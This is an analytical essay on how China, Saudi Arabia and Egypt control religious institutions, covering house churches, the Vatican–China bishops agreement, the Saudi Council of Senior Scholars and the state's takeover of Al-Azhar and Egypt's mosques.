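The Party set out its new policy in March 1982 in a circular known as Document 19. Its leaders still expected religion to die out, but only after a very long time, and they admitted that force had driven believers to meet in secret. They therefore told officials to reopen places of worship under the patriotic organizations. In principle, officials should not allow Protestants to worship at home, but they should not enforce the ban too rigidly. Members of the official church should try to persuade these worshippers to join them.

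That left local police to decide how much to tolerate. More detailed rules, the revised Regulations on Religious Affairs, came into force in 2018. That year the Party's United Front Work Department, which manages relations with groups outside the Party, also absorbed the state's religious affairs office. Under the regulations, believers who cannot yet register a church may apply for a temporary site, but the authorities first ask the official church for its opinion. People who knowingly provide premises for illegal worship risk fines of up to 200,000 yuan, which gives landlords a reason to evict house churches even before the police ask them to.

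Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026), an account of pressure on Catholics, lists four further sets of rules, on religious groups (2020), clergy (2021), online religion (2022) and places of worship (2023). The clergy rules require clergy to support the Party's leadership, and describe how the official conference approves and consecrates Catholic bishops without mentioning the pope. The 2022 rules confined online preaching to licensed bodies. In September 2025 a code of conduct for clergy banned live-streamed services and online religious teaching for children, according to a Catholic charity's findings in Angelus News' *Centennial of Chinese bishops highlights tension over sinicization, Rome ties*.

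### What registration gives a congregation

| | Registered | Unregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Building | May own a church and advertise its services | Rents rooms or meets online, and can lose them overnight |
| Clergy | Study at official seminaries and hold a state-recorded certificate | Chosen by the congregation or its own network, without legal status |
| Money | May accept offerings openly | Often uses private accounts, which prosecutors may treat as evidence of fraud |
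| Sermons | Officials may demand prior approval, and clergy attend political training | Free of prior approval until the police intervene |
| Children | Officials in many places bar them | Teaches them discreetly, which can provoke a raid |
| Main danger | Loss of its leaders, cross or building when policy changes | Closure, fines and detention |

Enforcement varies by province and sometimes by district. Registration also gives churches only limited protection. Between 2014 and 2016, officials in the coastal province of Zhejiang removed the crosses from more than a thousand churches, many of them registered. Gu Yuese led one of the country's largest official churches, in Hangzhou, and headed the provincial Christian council. After he objected to the campaign, he lost his post, and in January 2016 police detained him on suspicion of misusing funds.

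### Why many Christians accept it

Worshippers may choose a registered church for practical and religious reasons, not out of timidity or because they have been deceived. An official church offers a trained pastor, a legal Bible and a service that a teacher or civil servant can attend at lower risk. Many members also believe they have a duty to worship there. Three-Self preachers often cite Paul's instruction to the Romans to obey the governing authorities, and some fear that isolated house churches are vulnerable to sects.

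Archbishop Joseph Li Shan of Beijing gave a Catholic defense of state regulation of religion in Rome in November 2026, at a conference on the centenary of the first modern Chinese bishops. He said regulation "sets the legal boundaries for religious activity" and protects the Church's ordinary work, according to The Pillar's *Chinese bishops praise sinicization as synodality at conference in Rome*. He recalled that a church council in Shanghai had rejected reliance on Western powers in 1924, 25 years before communist rule. He also argued that Scripture and papal teaching support obedience to legitimate civil authority, Angelus News reported.

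Li could not have gained his office without the state's consent, so his speech is weak evidence of what he privately thinks. But he is right that foreign missions entered China under treaties that Western powers had imposed by force, and many Chinese Christians resented this. Even K. H. Ting, the best-known defender of the Three-Self Movement, did not think its control should be permanent. He compared the movement to scaffolding, which builders take down when the church is finished, but it is still in place.

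### Yang's three markets

*The Red, Black, and Gray Markets of Religion in China* (2006), by the Purdue University sociologist Fenggang Yang, is the most influential account of how legal and illegal religion affect each other. It treats religion as a market with three parts. The red market consists of religions the state permits, and the black market of those it bans. The grey market covers whatever has an ambiguous status, including unauthorized activity by legal groups and spiritual practices that people describe as culture or exercise. Yang has since classed house churches and underground Catholics as grey and banned sects such as the Shouters as black.

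His argument has three steps.

1. When the state limits the number and activities of legal religious groups, some people will turn to banned ones despite the danger.
2. When the state also punishes membership of banned groups, most people who find the legal groups unsatisfying will look for something in between.
3. The harsher the restriction and punishment, the larger the grey market will therefore be.

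The argument depends on demand for religion staying fairly steady. If people who are denied a congregation they like stop looking, restriction will shrink the whole market. The field studies collected in *Shades of Gray in the Changing Religious Markets of China* also found great variety within the grey market and movement between the three markets, so a congregation can change colour while keeping the same members.

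### Counting Christians

Testing the third step requires the number of unregistered believers, which nobody has. Even estimates of the total number of Christians differ widely. The main ones come from the government, the American Pew Research Center, and a team led by the sociologist Lu Yunfeng of Peking University. For Catholics, Human Rights Watch uses a figure of 12 million.

| Estimate | Protestants | Catholics | Basis |
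|---|---|---|---|
| Government white paper, 2018 | 38 million | 6 million | Official count of believers |
| Pew, for 2010 | 58 million | 9 million | All ages, including estimates for unregistered churches |
| Pew's analysis of a 2018 national survey | About 20 million, both churches together | | Adults who name Christianity as their religion |
| Lu and colleagues, 2019 | About 40 million | Not estimated | A family survey, plus an allowance for believers who hide their faith |

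Much of the gap comes from survey methods. Surveys usually leave out children, and the Chinese word for religion, *zongjiao*, suggests formal membership of an organization. When another 2018 survey asked which deities people believed in and let them choose several, about 7 percent of adults picked Jesus or the Catholic name for God, and many of them also believed in the Buddha or other deities. Some Christians will not tell interviewers about their faith, and Lu's team estimated that there were more than ten million such Protestants. Officials also have reasons to report low numbers, and churches and mission groups have reasons to report high ones.

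Yang's prediction best fits the period before 1982. By the Party's own figures in Document 19, the number of Protestants rose from 700,000 in 1949 to 3 million, although every church had been closed for more than a decade. But the number grew much faster after the Party relaxed its policy, and growth seems to have stalled as restrictions tightened again. About 2 percent of adults called themselves Christian in both 2010 and 2018. Yang had projected about 247 million Christians by 2030, but no national survey suggests anything close to that.

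He could answer that fear makes more believers lie to interviewers, so flat survey results may conceal growth. That is possible, but then surveys cannot confirm his theory. The prediction concerns the grey market's size, and a house church may grow by taking members from a nearby Three-Self church, without increasing the total number of Christians. On present evidence, the theory is better at explaining why unregistered religion survives repression than at predicting how large it will become.

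### Why the police often leave house churches alone

Police can quickly close a house church if they know where it meets, but they may then lose track of its members. In *Authoritarian Containment* (2018), the political scientist Marie-Eve Reny argued that many urban police bureaus therefore prefer an informal bargain. They let a church meet if it stays small, avoids politics and publicity, keeps its distance from foreigners and tells them what it is doing. The pastor can run his church without joining the Three-Self Movement, and the risk of losing that freedom gives him a reason to cooperate.

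Reny distinguished containment from repression and co-optation, since the state gives these pastors no post or salary and can end the deal at any time. The deal also discourages churches from uniting, because each pastor depends on his own relationship with the local police, and a federation of house churches would endanger all of them. If the state forced every congregation underground, these incentives would disappear and the police would know less about them.

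Her account draws on interviews in Chinese cities and, like Spires's fieldwork on illegal NGOs, probably makes survival look more common than it is. It also describes conditions before the 2018 regulations took full effect. Local officials now have less freedom to overlook an illegal church. IANS's *China introduces measures to encourage people to report 'illegal' religious activities* (2026) cites Human Rights Watch's finding that more than 12 cities introduced such measures in the first half of 2026, some with rewards. An officer who has privately agreed to ignore a congregation can now get into trouble if a neighbour reports it.

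### Zion Church

Zion Church in Beijing had grown beyond the limits of this kind of bargain. Ezra Jin (Jin Mingri) founded it in 2007, and it reached about 1,500 members. In 2018 the authorities closed its premises after it refused to install government surveillance equipment. It moved online, where up to 10,000 people joined its services, according to Christianity Daily's *Detained Chinese Pastor Ezra Jin Receives Bible After Legal Challenge Sets Precedent*. By then it had followers in 40 cities, so no single police bureau could contain it.

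On 10 October 2025 police detained Jin and other members in several cities. Prosecutors first alleged illegal use of information networks. US President Donald Trump raised the case with Xi Jinping in May 2026, and Jin landed in Los Angeles on 4 July. Chinese officials told him his release was a goodwill gesture for American Independence Day, according to the rights group ChinaAid, quoted in The Straits Times' *China frees jailed pastor Ezra Jin*.

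Two weeks after he reunited with his family, prosecutors indicted eight of his colleagues for fraud and illegal business. The pastor Wang Cong is accused of fraud for collecting about 660,000 yuan in offerings for an unregistered church between 2019 and 2025, according to her husband's account of the legal papers in The Straits Times' *Families of detained Chinese Christians cling to faith in legal limbo*. On this reasoning, donors who know where their money is going are still victims of fraud, because the church had no legal right to receive it. Any house church that takes a collection would be open to the same charge. The court set a trial for mid-August and then postponed it.

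Prosecutors are already using the fraud charge elsewhere. On 12 November 2026 a court in Xi'an tried Gao Quanfu, the 70-year-old pastor of a sister congregation, for fraud over members' donations and ended the hearing without a verdict. Police detained two lawyers, according to Christian Solidarity Worldwide, a British advocacy group quoted in IBTimes UK's *Chinese Court Holds One-Day Fraud Trial for 70-Year-Old Pastor Over Church Donations* (2026). The eight Zion leaders were still in detention. Ruth Wang, a lawyer who had represented Zion members, fled to Taiwan in September after the authorities threatened to close her firm, according to Human Rights Watch's *China Wants Citizens to Report 'Illegal' Religious Practice* (2026).

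### The agreement between Beijing and the Vatican

Unlike house churches, Catholics have a head abroad with whom Beijing can negotiate, and on 22 September 2018 the Holy See and China signed a provisional agreement on appointing bishops. Neither side has published the text. Aleteia's *Chinese bishops* (2026) describes how it works in practice. A local election, usually organized by the Patriotic Association, produces a candidate. Officials send his name to Rome, the pope decides whether to approve it, and both sides announce the appointment on the day of the ordination. Rome agreed not to appoint bishops without Beijing's consent, according to Cardiel's *Vatican confirms two bishops ordained in China under agreement*.

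Pope Francis also recognized the living official bishops who had been ordained without papal approval. The two sides renewed the agreement for two years in 2020 and 2022, and for four years in 2024, so it now runs until October 2028.

Aleteia counts 21 appointments under the agreement, the latest in Haimen, where the new bishop was ordained on 15 October 2026. Sources disagree about how many of these Leo XIV, who became pope in May 2025, has made. Aleteia's *Leo XIV appoints bishop to Chinese diocese vacant 80 years* (2026) counted the bishop of Datong, ordained on 31 August, as his seventh. The bishops of Chongqing and Haimen followed, which would make nine, but the outlet's October article still gives seven. On either count, Leo has approved bishops much faster than Francis did. Still, 68 of the 145 dioceses on Rome's map of China have no bishop, in large part because Beijing recognizes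 only 106 dioceses on the mainland and draws their borders differently.

Beijing has not always followed the agreed procedure. In 2023 it installed Bishop Shen Bin in Shanghai without Rome's approval, which Francis granted afterwards. In April 2025, between Francis's death and Leo's election, official bodies chose two more bishops, including one for Xinxiang, where Rome already recognized an underground bishop, Joseph Zhang Weizhu. Leo later approved both choices.

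Human Rights Watch stresses that no pope has used his veto. The veto may still matter, because the process is secret and Rome can object to a name before anyone formally submits it. But popes have accepted men whom Beijing had already installed or chosen, so officials have little reason to fear a refusal.

Cardinal Joseph Zen, the retired bishop of Hong Kong, has been the agreement's fiercest critic. He called it an "incredible betrayal" of China's Catholics (LifeSiteNews, *New Chinese bishop approved by Pope Leo, CCP officially consecrated*, 2026) and accused Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, of lying about conditions in China. His main objection is that Rome endorsed the Party's church and left those who had suffered for their loyalty to the pope without a defender.

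Parolin concedes that the agreement is imperfect but says that the two sides now have a basic consensus on how to appoint bishops, according to EFE's *León XIV nombra un nuevo obispo chino* (2026). The Holy See defends the agreement mainly as a way to preserve unity, because illicit ordinations had threatened a permanent schism. The agreement gives the pope the final word, at least formally. A researcher told Aleteia that popes still approve elected candidates in many European dioceses. The procedures are similar, but no ruling party organizes the European elections.

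### Underground Catholics after 2018

The experience of the communities Zen defends helps in assessing his charge. In 2018 the Vatican asked Guo Xijin, the underground bishop of Mindong in south-eastern China, to step down in favour of an official bishop and become that bishop's deputy. Guo agreed, but refused to join the official structures on the government's terms. He temporarily lost his home in 2020 and gave up his public duties later that year.

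Vatican guidelines from 2019 allowed priests to register while stating in writing that they remained faithful to Catholic doctrine, and asked for respect for those who could not register in good conscience. But a Catholic who left China in 2024 told Human Rights Watch that police had arrested underground clergy and said the Vatican had ordered them to join the Patriotic Association. In Czechoslovakia, by contrast, a Vatican ban had helped priests leave the regime's association.

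Joining the official church did not end the pressure on Catholics. ZENIT's *Human Rights Watch* (2026) recounts the experience of a man who fled in 2023. He said that after his community joined, some priests had to leave the county, the authorities cancelled the choir, and Mass moved to hours when few could attend. Since December 2025, all Catholic clergy have had to hand in their travel documents and get permission even for private trips abroad.

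Human Rights Watch cannot work inside China, so these accounts come from interviews with nine people outside the country. People who fled are likely to have had worse experiences than those who stayed. *China raises pressure on underground Catholics to join official church* (AP, 2026) quotes the Chinese Foreign Ministry as saying that Human Rights Watch "fabricates all manner of lies and rumors". The details of the accounts nevertheless fit the published regulations and the treatment of Bishop Guo.

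The agreement is unlikely to be the main cause of the crackdown, since house churches, which have no such agreement, faced the same tightening. But it has left underground bishops who die or retire without underground successors, because Rome no longer names bishops without Beijing's approval. An official in Rome told Aleteia that six or seven clandestine bishops remain whom Beijing does not recognize. A priest abroad told Human Rights Watch that underground communities might survive for a while with their priests, but not in the long run.

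Leo has said he will keep the agreement "in the short term" and is listening to Chinese Catholics on both sides. He has made no public promise beyond that.

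## State-paid Islamic scholars in Saudi Arabia and Egypt

Religious authority in Sunni Islam belongs to the ulama, the scholars of Islamic law, who gain influence when believers respect their learning. There is no pope with whom a government could sign an agreement on appointments. Believers can ask a scholar for a fatwa, a nonbinding opinion on whether something such as a mortgage or a war is permissible, and if they dislike the answer, they can ask another scholar. A ruler who wants religious backing therefore needs respected scholars on his payroll and some way to stop others from contradicting them. Saudi and Egyptian rulers have pursued both aims. The Saudi royal family had scholars as partners before it had a kingdom, while Egypt's military rulers took over al-Azhar, an institution almost a thousand years old.

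### The bargain behind the Saudi kingdom

In the 1740s Muhammad ibn Saud, who ruled a small town in central Arabia, allied himself with Muhammad ibn Abd al-Wahhab, a preacher who wanted to rid Islam of practices such as venerating saints' tombs. The alliance gave the ruler a religious justification for conquest and the preacher an army. Nabil Mouline, in *The Functioning of the Committee of Senior Scholars* (2015), calls the result a division of labour. The preacher's descendants and disciples took charge of religion and social life, while the Saud family kept control of politics.

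Mouline adds that each side kept trying to control the other. Ibn Abd al-Wahhab dominated at first. In the nineteenth century the balance shifted towards the rulers, who alone collected taxes, claimed the sole right to use force and pursued their own religious policy. Oil money shifted it further in their favour after King Abdulaziz united the kingdom in 1932. Marriage also tied the two families together. Ismail writes in *Saudi Clerics and Shia Islam* that the daughter of a leading scholar from Ibn Abd al-Wahhab's family, the Al al-Shaykh, married Abdulaziz and became the mother of King Faisal.

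*Is Saudi Arabia a Theocracy?* (Al-Atawneh, 2009) discusses the anthropologist Madawi al-Rasheed's description of the monarchy as "politically secular" and "socially religious". In her view, the official scholars guard the social order and have given up any political authority. They have had a large say over schools, courts and public morals, but the royal family decides on war, alliances and the succession, and then asks the scholars to explain why its decisions are lawful.

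### The Council of Senior Scholars

Until his death in 1969, Saudi Arabia's Grand Mufti, Muhammad ibn Ibrahim Al al-Shaykh, ran the courts, supervised girls' schools and issued fatwas that sometimes annoyed the government. King Faisal left the post empty and divided up its powers, giving the courts to a new justice ministry. In 1971 he created the Council of Senior Scholars, whose members he picked himself, and a smaller permanent committee to handle fatwas. The committee had only four members at first, according to an encyclopedia entry, *al-Lajna al-Dāʾima lil-Buḥūth al-ʿIlmiyya wa-l-Iftāʾ*, and it belonged to a government agency that also handled the Council's logistics.

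The permanent committee researches questions, writes papers for the Council and answers requests from officials and the public. According to Saudipedia's *Council of Senior Scholars*, the cabinet appoints the Council's secretary-general, who holds a civil service grade. King Fahd later revived the post of Grand Mufti and in 1994 made its holder head of the Council.

The king appoints every member of the Council of Senior Scholars by royal order, and scholars outside the Council have no vote. He can also re-form the whole body. King Salman did so in October 2020, according to Al Arabiya's *Saudi Arabia restructures Shura Council, Council of Senior Scholars* (2020), and again in September 2024. Saudi Gazette (2024) reported that the 2024 Council had 21 members, including its chairman. The king can remove a scholar quietly by leaving his name off the next list.

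In October 2009 Saad al-Shithri, a member of Saudi Arabia's Council of Senior Scholars, criticized the mixing of men and women at a new university named after King Abdullah. The king dismissed him within days. King Salman made him a royal adviser in 2015, so a dismissed scholar may regain favour under the next ruler.

### The fatwas of 1979 and 1990

On 20 November 1979 Juhayman al-Utaybi and several hundred armed followers seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca. They proclaimed one of the group the Mahdi, a redeemer whom many Muslims expect before the end of the world. Islamic law forbids fighting in the sanctuary, and the government was not sure its soldiers would open fire there, so King Khalid asked the senior scholars for a ruling.

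Some 30 Saudi scholars signed a fatwa telling the authorities to call on the rebels in the Sacred Mosque to surrender, and allowing force if they refused. The scholars relied on a verse of the Qur'an that forbids fighting at the mosque unless the enemy fights there first. The troops needed two weeks to retake the mosque, and in January 1980 the government beheaded 63 of the captured men.

King Khalid badly needed the scholars that week, and they benefited from this. He gave the religious establishment more power over education and sidelined liberal intellectuals. But the scholars were also under some pressure, because Juhayman had studied in circles close to some of them and they had reason to distance themselves from him.

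After Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, King Fahd agreed to admit American troops, who began to arrive within days. Many Saudis objected to a mostly non-Muslim army in the country of Mecca and Medina. On 13 August the Council declared that a ruler must defend his country by every means available and may invite foreign forces to help.

The Saudi government obtained a fatwa before the assault in 1979, but in 1990 the fatwa came after American troops had arrived. The scholars may have lost influence in the meantime, or the difference may only reflect who was going to fight, since American soldiers did not need a Saudi scholar's permission.

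The Council also supports the royal succession. From 2014 to 2017 the heir changed from Prince Muqrin to Muhammad bin Nayef and then to Mohammed bin Salman. The Council used the same Qur'anic verses to urge loyalty to each, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2018), an American research institute.

### The removals of 1992

The arrival of American troops turned many younger preachers against the government, especially those of an Islamist movement known as the Sahwa ("awakening"). In 1991 they and their allies petitioned King Fahd for reforms. Abdulaziz ibn Baz, the country's most respected official scholar, supported the petition, but the Council then criticized the petitioners for making it public. In 1992 more than a hundred clerics and academics signed a longer and harsher document, the Memorandum of Advice, and the government wanted the Council to condemn it.

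The Council did so, but seven members did not sign, citing ill health. In December Fahd retired all seven, also on grounds of health, and appointed ten new members.

This is the clearest case in which Council members and the king wanted different things. Although none of the seven had publicly defended the memorandum, they lost their seats for staying silent. Their removal gave their replacements a strong reason to sign when the government next asked.

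### Silencing unofficial voices

Control over 20 scholars gives the Saudi state less influence when thousands of others can answer religious questions on television and online. In August 2010 King Abdullah ordered that fatwas should be "only issued by members of the Council of Senior Religious Scholars" and others with permission. He exempted answers to personal questions about matters such as worship. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary, similar restrictions had existed since at least 2005, but officials had seldom enforced them.

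The order benefited the Council's members by protecting them from competitors, though much of the comment at the time treated it as an attack on the clergy. Like official trade unions, they received a monopoly in return for obedience.

In March 2011, as protests spread across the Arab world, Saudi Arabia's Council of Senior Scholars declared that demonstrations were un-Islamic. Later that month King Abdullah announced new money for mosques, fatwa offices and the religious police, and forbade the media to criticize the Council's members. Scholars who disagreed with the Council faced prison. Police arrested Sulaiman al-Reshoudi, a former judge, after he published a fatwa on the right of assembly, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In 2013 a court sentenced Abdullah al-Hamid, who had co-founded a civil rights association with al-Reshoudi, to 11 years in prison. The political scientist Stéphane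 Lacroix describes al-Hamid as the intellectual inspiration for demands for a constitutional monarchy since 2003.

Pressure grew after Mohammed bin Salman became crown prince in June 2017. That September police arrested dozens of preachers, writers and academics, including Salman al-Awda, a preacher with some 14 million Twitter followers who had just tweeted in support of a possible reconciliation with Qatar. Prosecutors later sought the death penalty for him. Al-Awda had become one of the country's more liberal Islamist voices, so the arrests were not aimed only at opponents of social reform.

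Later the same month the king lifted the ban on women driving. His order cited the view of most Council members that nothing in Islamic law prohibited women from driving, although official scholars had defended the ban for decades. Some may have changed their minds, and others may always have thought the ban a matter of custom, but their agreement is poor evidence of either because so many preachers had just been jailed.

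The Saudi government took away the religious police's power of arrest in 2016. According to EGIC's *Reforming Saudi Arabia's Religious Establishment* (2024), earlier governments won over very conservative clerics by giving them posts in official bodies, and the crown prince has increased pressure on those who refuse to support his direction. Clerics who want to support it may also be excluded. Alhussein (2020), in *Saudi Arabia Champions "Moderate Islam," Underpinning Reform Efforts*, finds that the state has kept even scholars who were not arrested from shaping its new "moderate Islam" and has left one senior official to define it.

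### A new Grand Mufti

Sheikh Abdulaziz Al al-Shaykh, who had been Grand Mufti since 1999, died on 23 September 2025. A month later, the king named Saleh al-Fawzan to succeed him on the crown prince's proposal, according to Arab News' *Sheikh Saleh Al-Fawzan appointed Grand Mufti of Saudi Arabia* (2025). Al-Fawzan also became head of the Council and of the state's fatwa agency. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) gave his age as 90 and called him ultraconservative. AFP's *Saudi names conservative grand mufti despite sweeping social change* (2025) mentions his controversial remarks on child marriage and Shiite Muslims.

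Although the crown prince has opened cinemas and brought in pop concerts, he may have chosen al-Fawzan, a strict scholar, because he values obedience above agreement. Al-Fawzan had spent decades teaching that Muslims must obey their ruler and must not criticize him in public. A strict cleric who accepts the concerts in silence may also reassure conservative Saudis more than a liberal one who praises them. This is an inference from al-Fawzan's record, because the royal court did not explain its decision.

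The post has usually gone to the Al al-Shaykh family, the preacher's descendants, but neither al-Fawzan nor Ibn Baz, Grand Mufti in the 1990s, came from it. The king can evidently pass over the family when he prefers another candidate.

### Al-Azhar before 1961

Al-Azhar began as a mosque in Cairo in the tenth century, under a Shia dynasty, and later became the most prestigious centre of Sunni learning. It now includes a university, a nationwide network of schools and several research bodies. Its head, the Sheikh al-Azhar, influences Muslims far beyond Egypt.

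For centuries Egypt's religious institutions were funded by endowments, known as *waqf*. A donor permanently gave land or buildings to a mosque, school or charity, and the rent made the scholars partly independent of the ruler. *Conflict and Cooperation between the State and Religious Institutions in Contemporary Egypt* (Moustafa 2000) traces how governments took this income away. Muhammad Ali, who ruled from 1805 to 1848, nationalized about 620,000 acres of endowed land. By 1952 endowments had recovered to 12 percent of Egypt's arable land. That year army officers led by Gamal Abdel Nasser seized power, and their land reform put this land under a new Ministry of Endowments. The government could now reward scholars who cooperated and withhold money from those who did not. In 1955 it also abolished the Islamic courts, where scholars had served as judges.

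Nasser's government took over the income of Egypt's Islamic scholars and then paid them from the state budget, whereas Soviet officials controlled the Orthodox Church without funding it.

### Nasser's law

Parliament passed Law 103 on 22 June 1961, in a hurried session that dozens of members missed. According to Amwal Al Ghad's *Egypt*, which is based on the recollections of the politician Fathi Radwan, the speaker, future president Anwar Sadat, warned those present that opponents of the 1952 revolution had been "crushed underfoot" and that opponents of this one would share their fate.

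The law changed who held power inside Al-Azhar:

- The president chose the Sheikh al-Azhar.
- Al-Azhar's money passed through state channels, and the Ministry of Endowments supervised it.
- Four ministries and three government-appointed education experts gained seats on its governing council.
- Al-Azhar had to open colleges in subjects such as medicine and engineering, whose deans also joined the council and diluted the religious scholars' vote.

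The government had put military officers in charge as temporary directors from 1959 to break resistance. Between 1959 and 1963 the faculty shrank from 298 to 215. Moustafa reports that the 83 who left are usually assumed to have been the loudest opponents, because many of the oldest scholars stayed, so retirement cannot explain the fall. Committees set up in 1963 removed another 45 scholars by 1968.

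Besides using force, the government found allies among scholars who had long wanted reform, as the Soviet police had done with the Renovationists. Muhammad al-Bahay, one such reformer, became minister of endowments. But Nasser, unlike Trotsky, wanted the institution to stay whole and respected, because he planned to use it.

Al-Azhar's scholars issued fatwas in favour of Gamal Abdel Nasser's land reform. Nasser broadcast their rulings across the Arab world in his rivalry with Saudi Arabia, where King Faisal had his own scholars. Under Anwar Sadat, Al-Azhar approved the reversal of the land reform and endorsed the 1979 peace treaty with Israel. Under Hosni Mubarak, it approved Egypt's part in the 1991 Gulf War. Islamic law allows scholars to disagree about land ownership and treaties, but Al-Azhar's scholars changed their rulings when the president changed.

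### What Al-Azhar got in return

Nationalization also brought Al-Azhar much more money. Its annual budget rose from about 1.5 million Egyptian pounds in 1952 to 7 million in 1966. Al-Azhar doubled its enrolment, paid its scholars more, built a new campus and expanded its schools. The number of its missions abroad rose sevenfold.

For *Religion and Politics in Egypt*, Malika Zeghal interviewed 35 Azhar-trained scholars in Cairo in 1992 and 1993. She argues that observers focused on Islamist militants and wrongly assumed that the ulama had submitted entirely to the state. In her account, the 1961 reform of Al-Azhar first forced the scholars into obedience, then gave them the means to become a political force from the 1970s. It produced far more graduates, who worked in far more places and had studied both religious and modern subjects. But they remained under state control. When some scholars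 planned a privately run centre for religious studies inside Al-Azhar in 1987, the government stopped them at once.

According to Moustafa, the scholars could use these resources when Mubarak needed their help to refute the militants who fought the government from 1992 to 1997 and who also rejected Al-Azhar's authority. Scholars who seemed to take orders would convince nobody, so he had to tolerate more dissent. Al-Azhar under Sheikh Jad al-Haqq attacked the platform of the United Nations population conference that Mubarak hosted in Cairo in 1994, and it defended female genital cutting after the government had condemned it. In February 1994 the State Council, an administrative court, made Al-Azhar's opinion binding on the culture ministry in licensing films and recordings that dealt with Islam.

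Moustafa argues that the scholars were not simply defending moral principles on which they would never have yielded, because they also won ground in other fields, such as censorship. Later events are harder for his explanation to account for. Jad al-Haqq died in March 1996, and within two weeks Mubarak appointed Muhammad Sayyid Tantawi, who agreed with the government on the population conference, genital cutting and bank interest. In 1998 Tantawi dismantled the board of an association of conservative Azhar scholars who had criticized him. The violence lasted until late 1997, so Mubarak still needed credible scholars when Al-Azhar's leadership began supporting the government again. The president's right to choose the sheikh evidently mattered more than the scholars' bargaining power.

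### How the state took over the mosques

Egypt's thousands of mosques, most of them private, posed a separate problem because a Friday sermon can reach a large crowd every week without anyone calling a meeting. Governments extended their control over the mosques in stages.

Egypt's Ministry of Endowments first subsidized private mosques, which gave it some leverage over them, and later annexed many. Mubarak's government also issued fewer permits for new private mosques. Moustafa gives the following counts.

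| Year | State mosques | Private mosques | State share | Private mosques with state aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 3,006 | 14,212 | 17% | 7% |
| 1982 | 6,071 | 26,622 | 19% | 27% |
| 1994 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 71% | Not available |

The round figures for 1994 appear to come from a magazine interview with the minister of endowments, who had an interest in showing that he was in charge. The growth after 1982 is probably real, but its size is less certain than the table makes it look.

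In the 1970s Sadat's government set up district offices in all 26 governorates (provinces) to license preachers. At each office, a committee screened would-be imams for radical sympathies, licensed those it approved and assigned them to mosques. Parliament later required preachers in private mosques to get a licence as well.

Officials then turned to the content of sermons. By the 1990s a council of ministry officials and senior scholars was sending state mosques a quarterly plan of acceptable topics. The minister told his interviewer in 1994 that he received a weekly report on excesses in the mosques, and estimated that about 20 preachers a week received penalties. That would come to roughly 1,000 penalties a year, including penalties other than dismissal.

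The army removed President Mohamed Morsi, of the Muslim Brotherhood, in July 2013, and the new government tightened all these controls. That September the ministry said it would bar some 55,000 unlicensed preachers whom it declared unfit, though it is unclear how many stopped. A 2014 law made preaching without a licence punishable by up to a year in prison. The ministry also began to set a single topic for every Friday sermon, closed unlicensed mosques and locked others between prayers.

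*Official Islam in the Arab World* (Brown 2017) reports interviews with Egyptian imams from these years. One nearly cried as he described how closely officials watched him. Another said that endorsing the 2014 constitution did not count as political but opposing it did. Others said their strictest instructions concerned the length of their sermons. Even supporters of the campaign told Brown that the ministry lacked the staff to carry it out fully.

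Saudi Arabia controls its pulpits more directly, because its Islamic affairs ministry employs the preachers. In December 2020, Saudi media reported that the ministry had dismissed about 100 preachers in Mecca and Qassim for failing to follow its instruction to denounce the Muslim Brotherhood in their sermons. The seven Council members had lost their seats in 1992 for a similar omission.

### The written sermon and verbal divorce

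In summer 2016 the Egyptian minister of endowments, Mohamed Mokhtar Gomaa, went beyond setting sermon topics and told preachers to read out a single sermon that his ministry had written. He carried the text into the pulpits of major mosques himself. Al-Azhar's leaders objected that preachers would stop educating themselves and that worshippers would see them as automatons. They also argued that a single text would freeze religious discourse, although President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi had called for a "renewal of religious discourse" the year before.

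Brown describes how Ahmed al-Tayeb, the Sheikh al-Azhar, won the dispute over the written sermon. He first obtained the support of the Body of Senior Scholars, Al-Azhar's highest council. He then met Sisi alone, and later met Gomaa with the president's evident backing. Gomaa made the written sermon optional.

The president backed the sheikh against a minister in that dispute, but in 2017 the sheikh opposed the president. That January Sisi asked for a law under which a divorce would count only if a registrar had recorded it. Under the existing rules, a Muslim husband could end his marriage by saying so, and his wife might have trouble proving it. Sisi told al-Tayeb in front of television cameras that the sheikh wore him out. On 5 February the Body of Senior Scholars unanimously ruled that verbal divorce was valid without witnesses or documents. It proposed penalties for husbands who failed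 to register a divorce promptly.

Sisi did not get a law banning verbal divorce. In 2023 he was still calling for a ban, while promising to do nothing contrary to Islamic law, according to *Religious Elites and the Egyptian State* (Abdelwahab 2023).

Al-Tayeb could probably refuse because Al-Azhar had gained autonomy since his appointment. He was a member of the ruling party when Mubarak appointed him in 2010, so he looked like another Tantawi. Mubarak fell the next year, and Al-Azhar's leaders used the political vacuum to press for autonomy (Carnegie Endowment 2013). In 2012 the ruling generals, who feared that the Brotherhood would win power and take over Al-Azhar, revived the Body of Senior Scholars by decree and gave it the right to elect future sheikhs. According to Brown, the Body also names its own members. The 2014 constitution protected the sheikh from dismissal. After the divorce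 dispute, a member of parliament drafted a bill to limit the sheikh's term, but it did not pass.

Al-Tayeb held office both before and after the rules changed, which makes the rules a likely cause of his boldness, although Sisi's need for religious support after 2013 must have helped too. He had sat beside Sisi at the announcement of Morsi's removal. In the following weeks he called for dialogue, and when the security forces killed hundreds of Morsi's supporters he left Cairo, which some observers took for a silent protest. He did not stop the authorities when they later crushed protests on Al-Azhar's own campus with arrests and expulsions. He has won disputes with the government over sermons, family law and fatwas, where his scholars can claim expertise, but he has not challenged its hold on power.

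### Who may issue a fatwa in Egypt

The next contest was over who could issue fatwas. In 2017 Al-Azhar and Dar al-Ifta, the state's fatwa office, drew up a list of scholars they considered qualified. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), they left out Gomaa and Usama al-Azhari, the president's adviser on religious affairs, saying that al-Azhari's doctorate was in the wrong subject. Usama al-Azhari became minister of endowments in 2024.

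A bill to regulate fatwas failed in 2020 because Al-Azhar and the ministry could not agree, according to the Egyptian Initiative for Personal Rights, a human rights group whose analysis Coptic Solidarity republished. Parliament passed a new version in May 2025, after amending it to suit Al-Azhar, and Sisi signed it as Law 86. The law reserves fatwas on public matters for the Body of Senior Scholars, Al-Azhar's research academy and Dar al-Ifta, according to MENA's *Sisi signs law regulating Islamic fatwas* (2025). Al-Azhar's fatwa centre, joint committees and qualified imams from the ministry may also answer private questions. When official fatwas conflict, Al-Azhar decides, according to CairoScene's *Egypt Passes Law Giving Al-Azhar Final Say on Contradicting Fatwa*.

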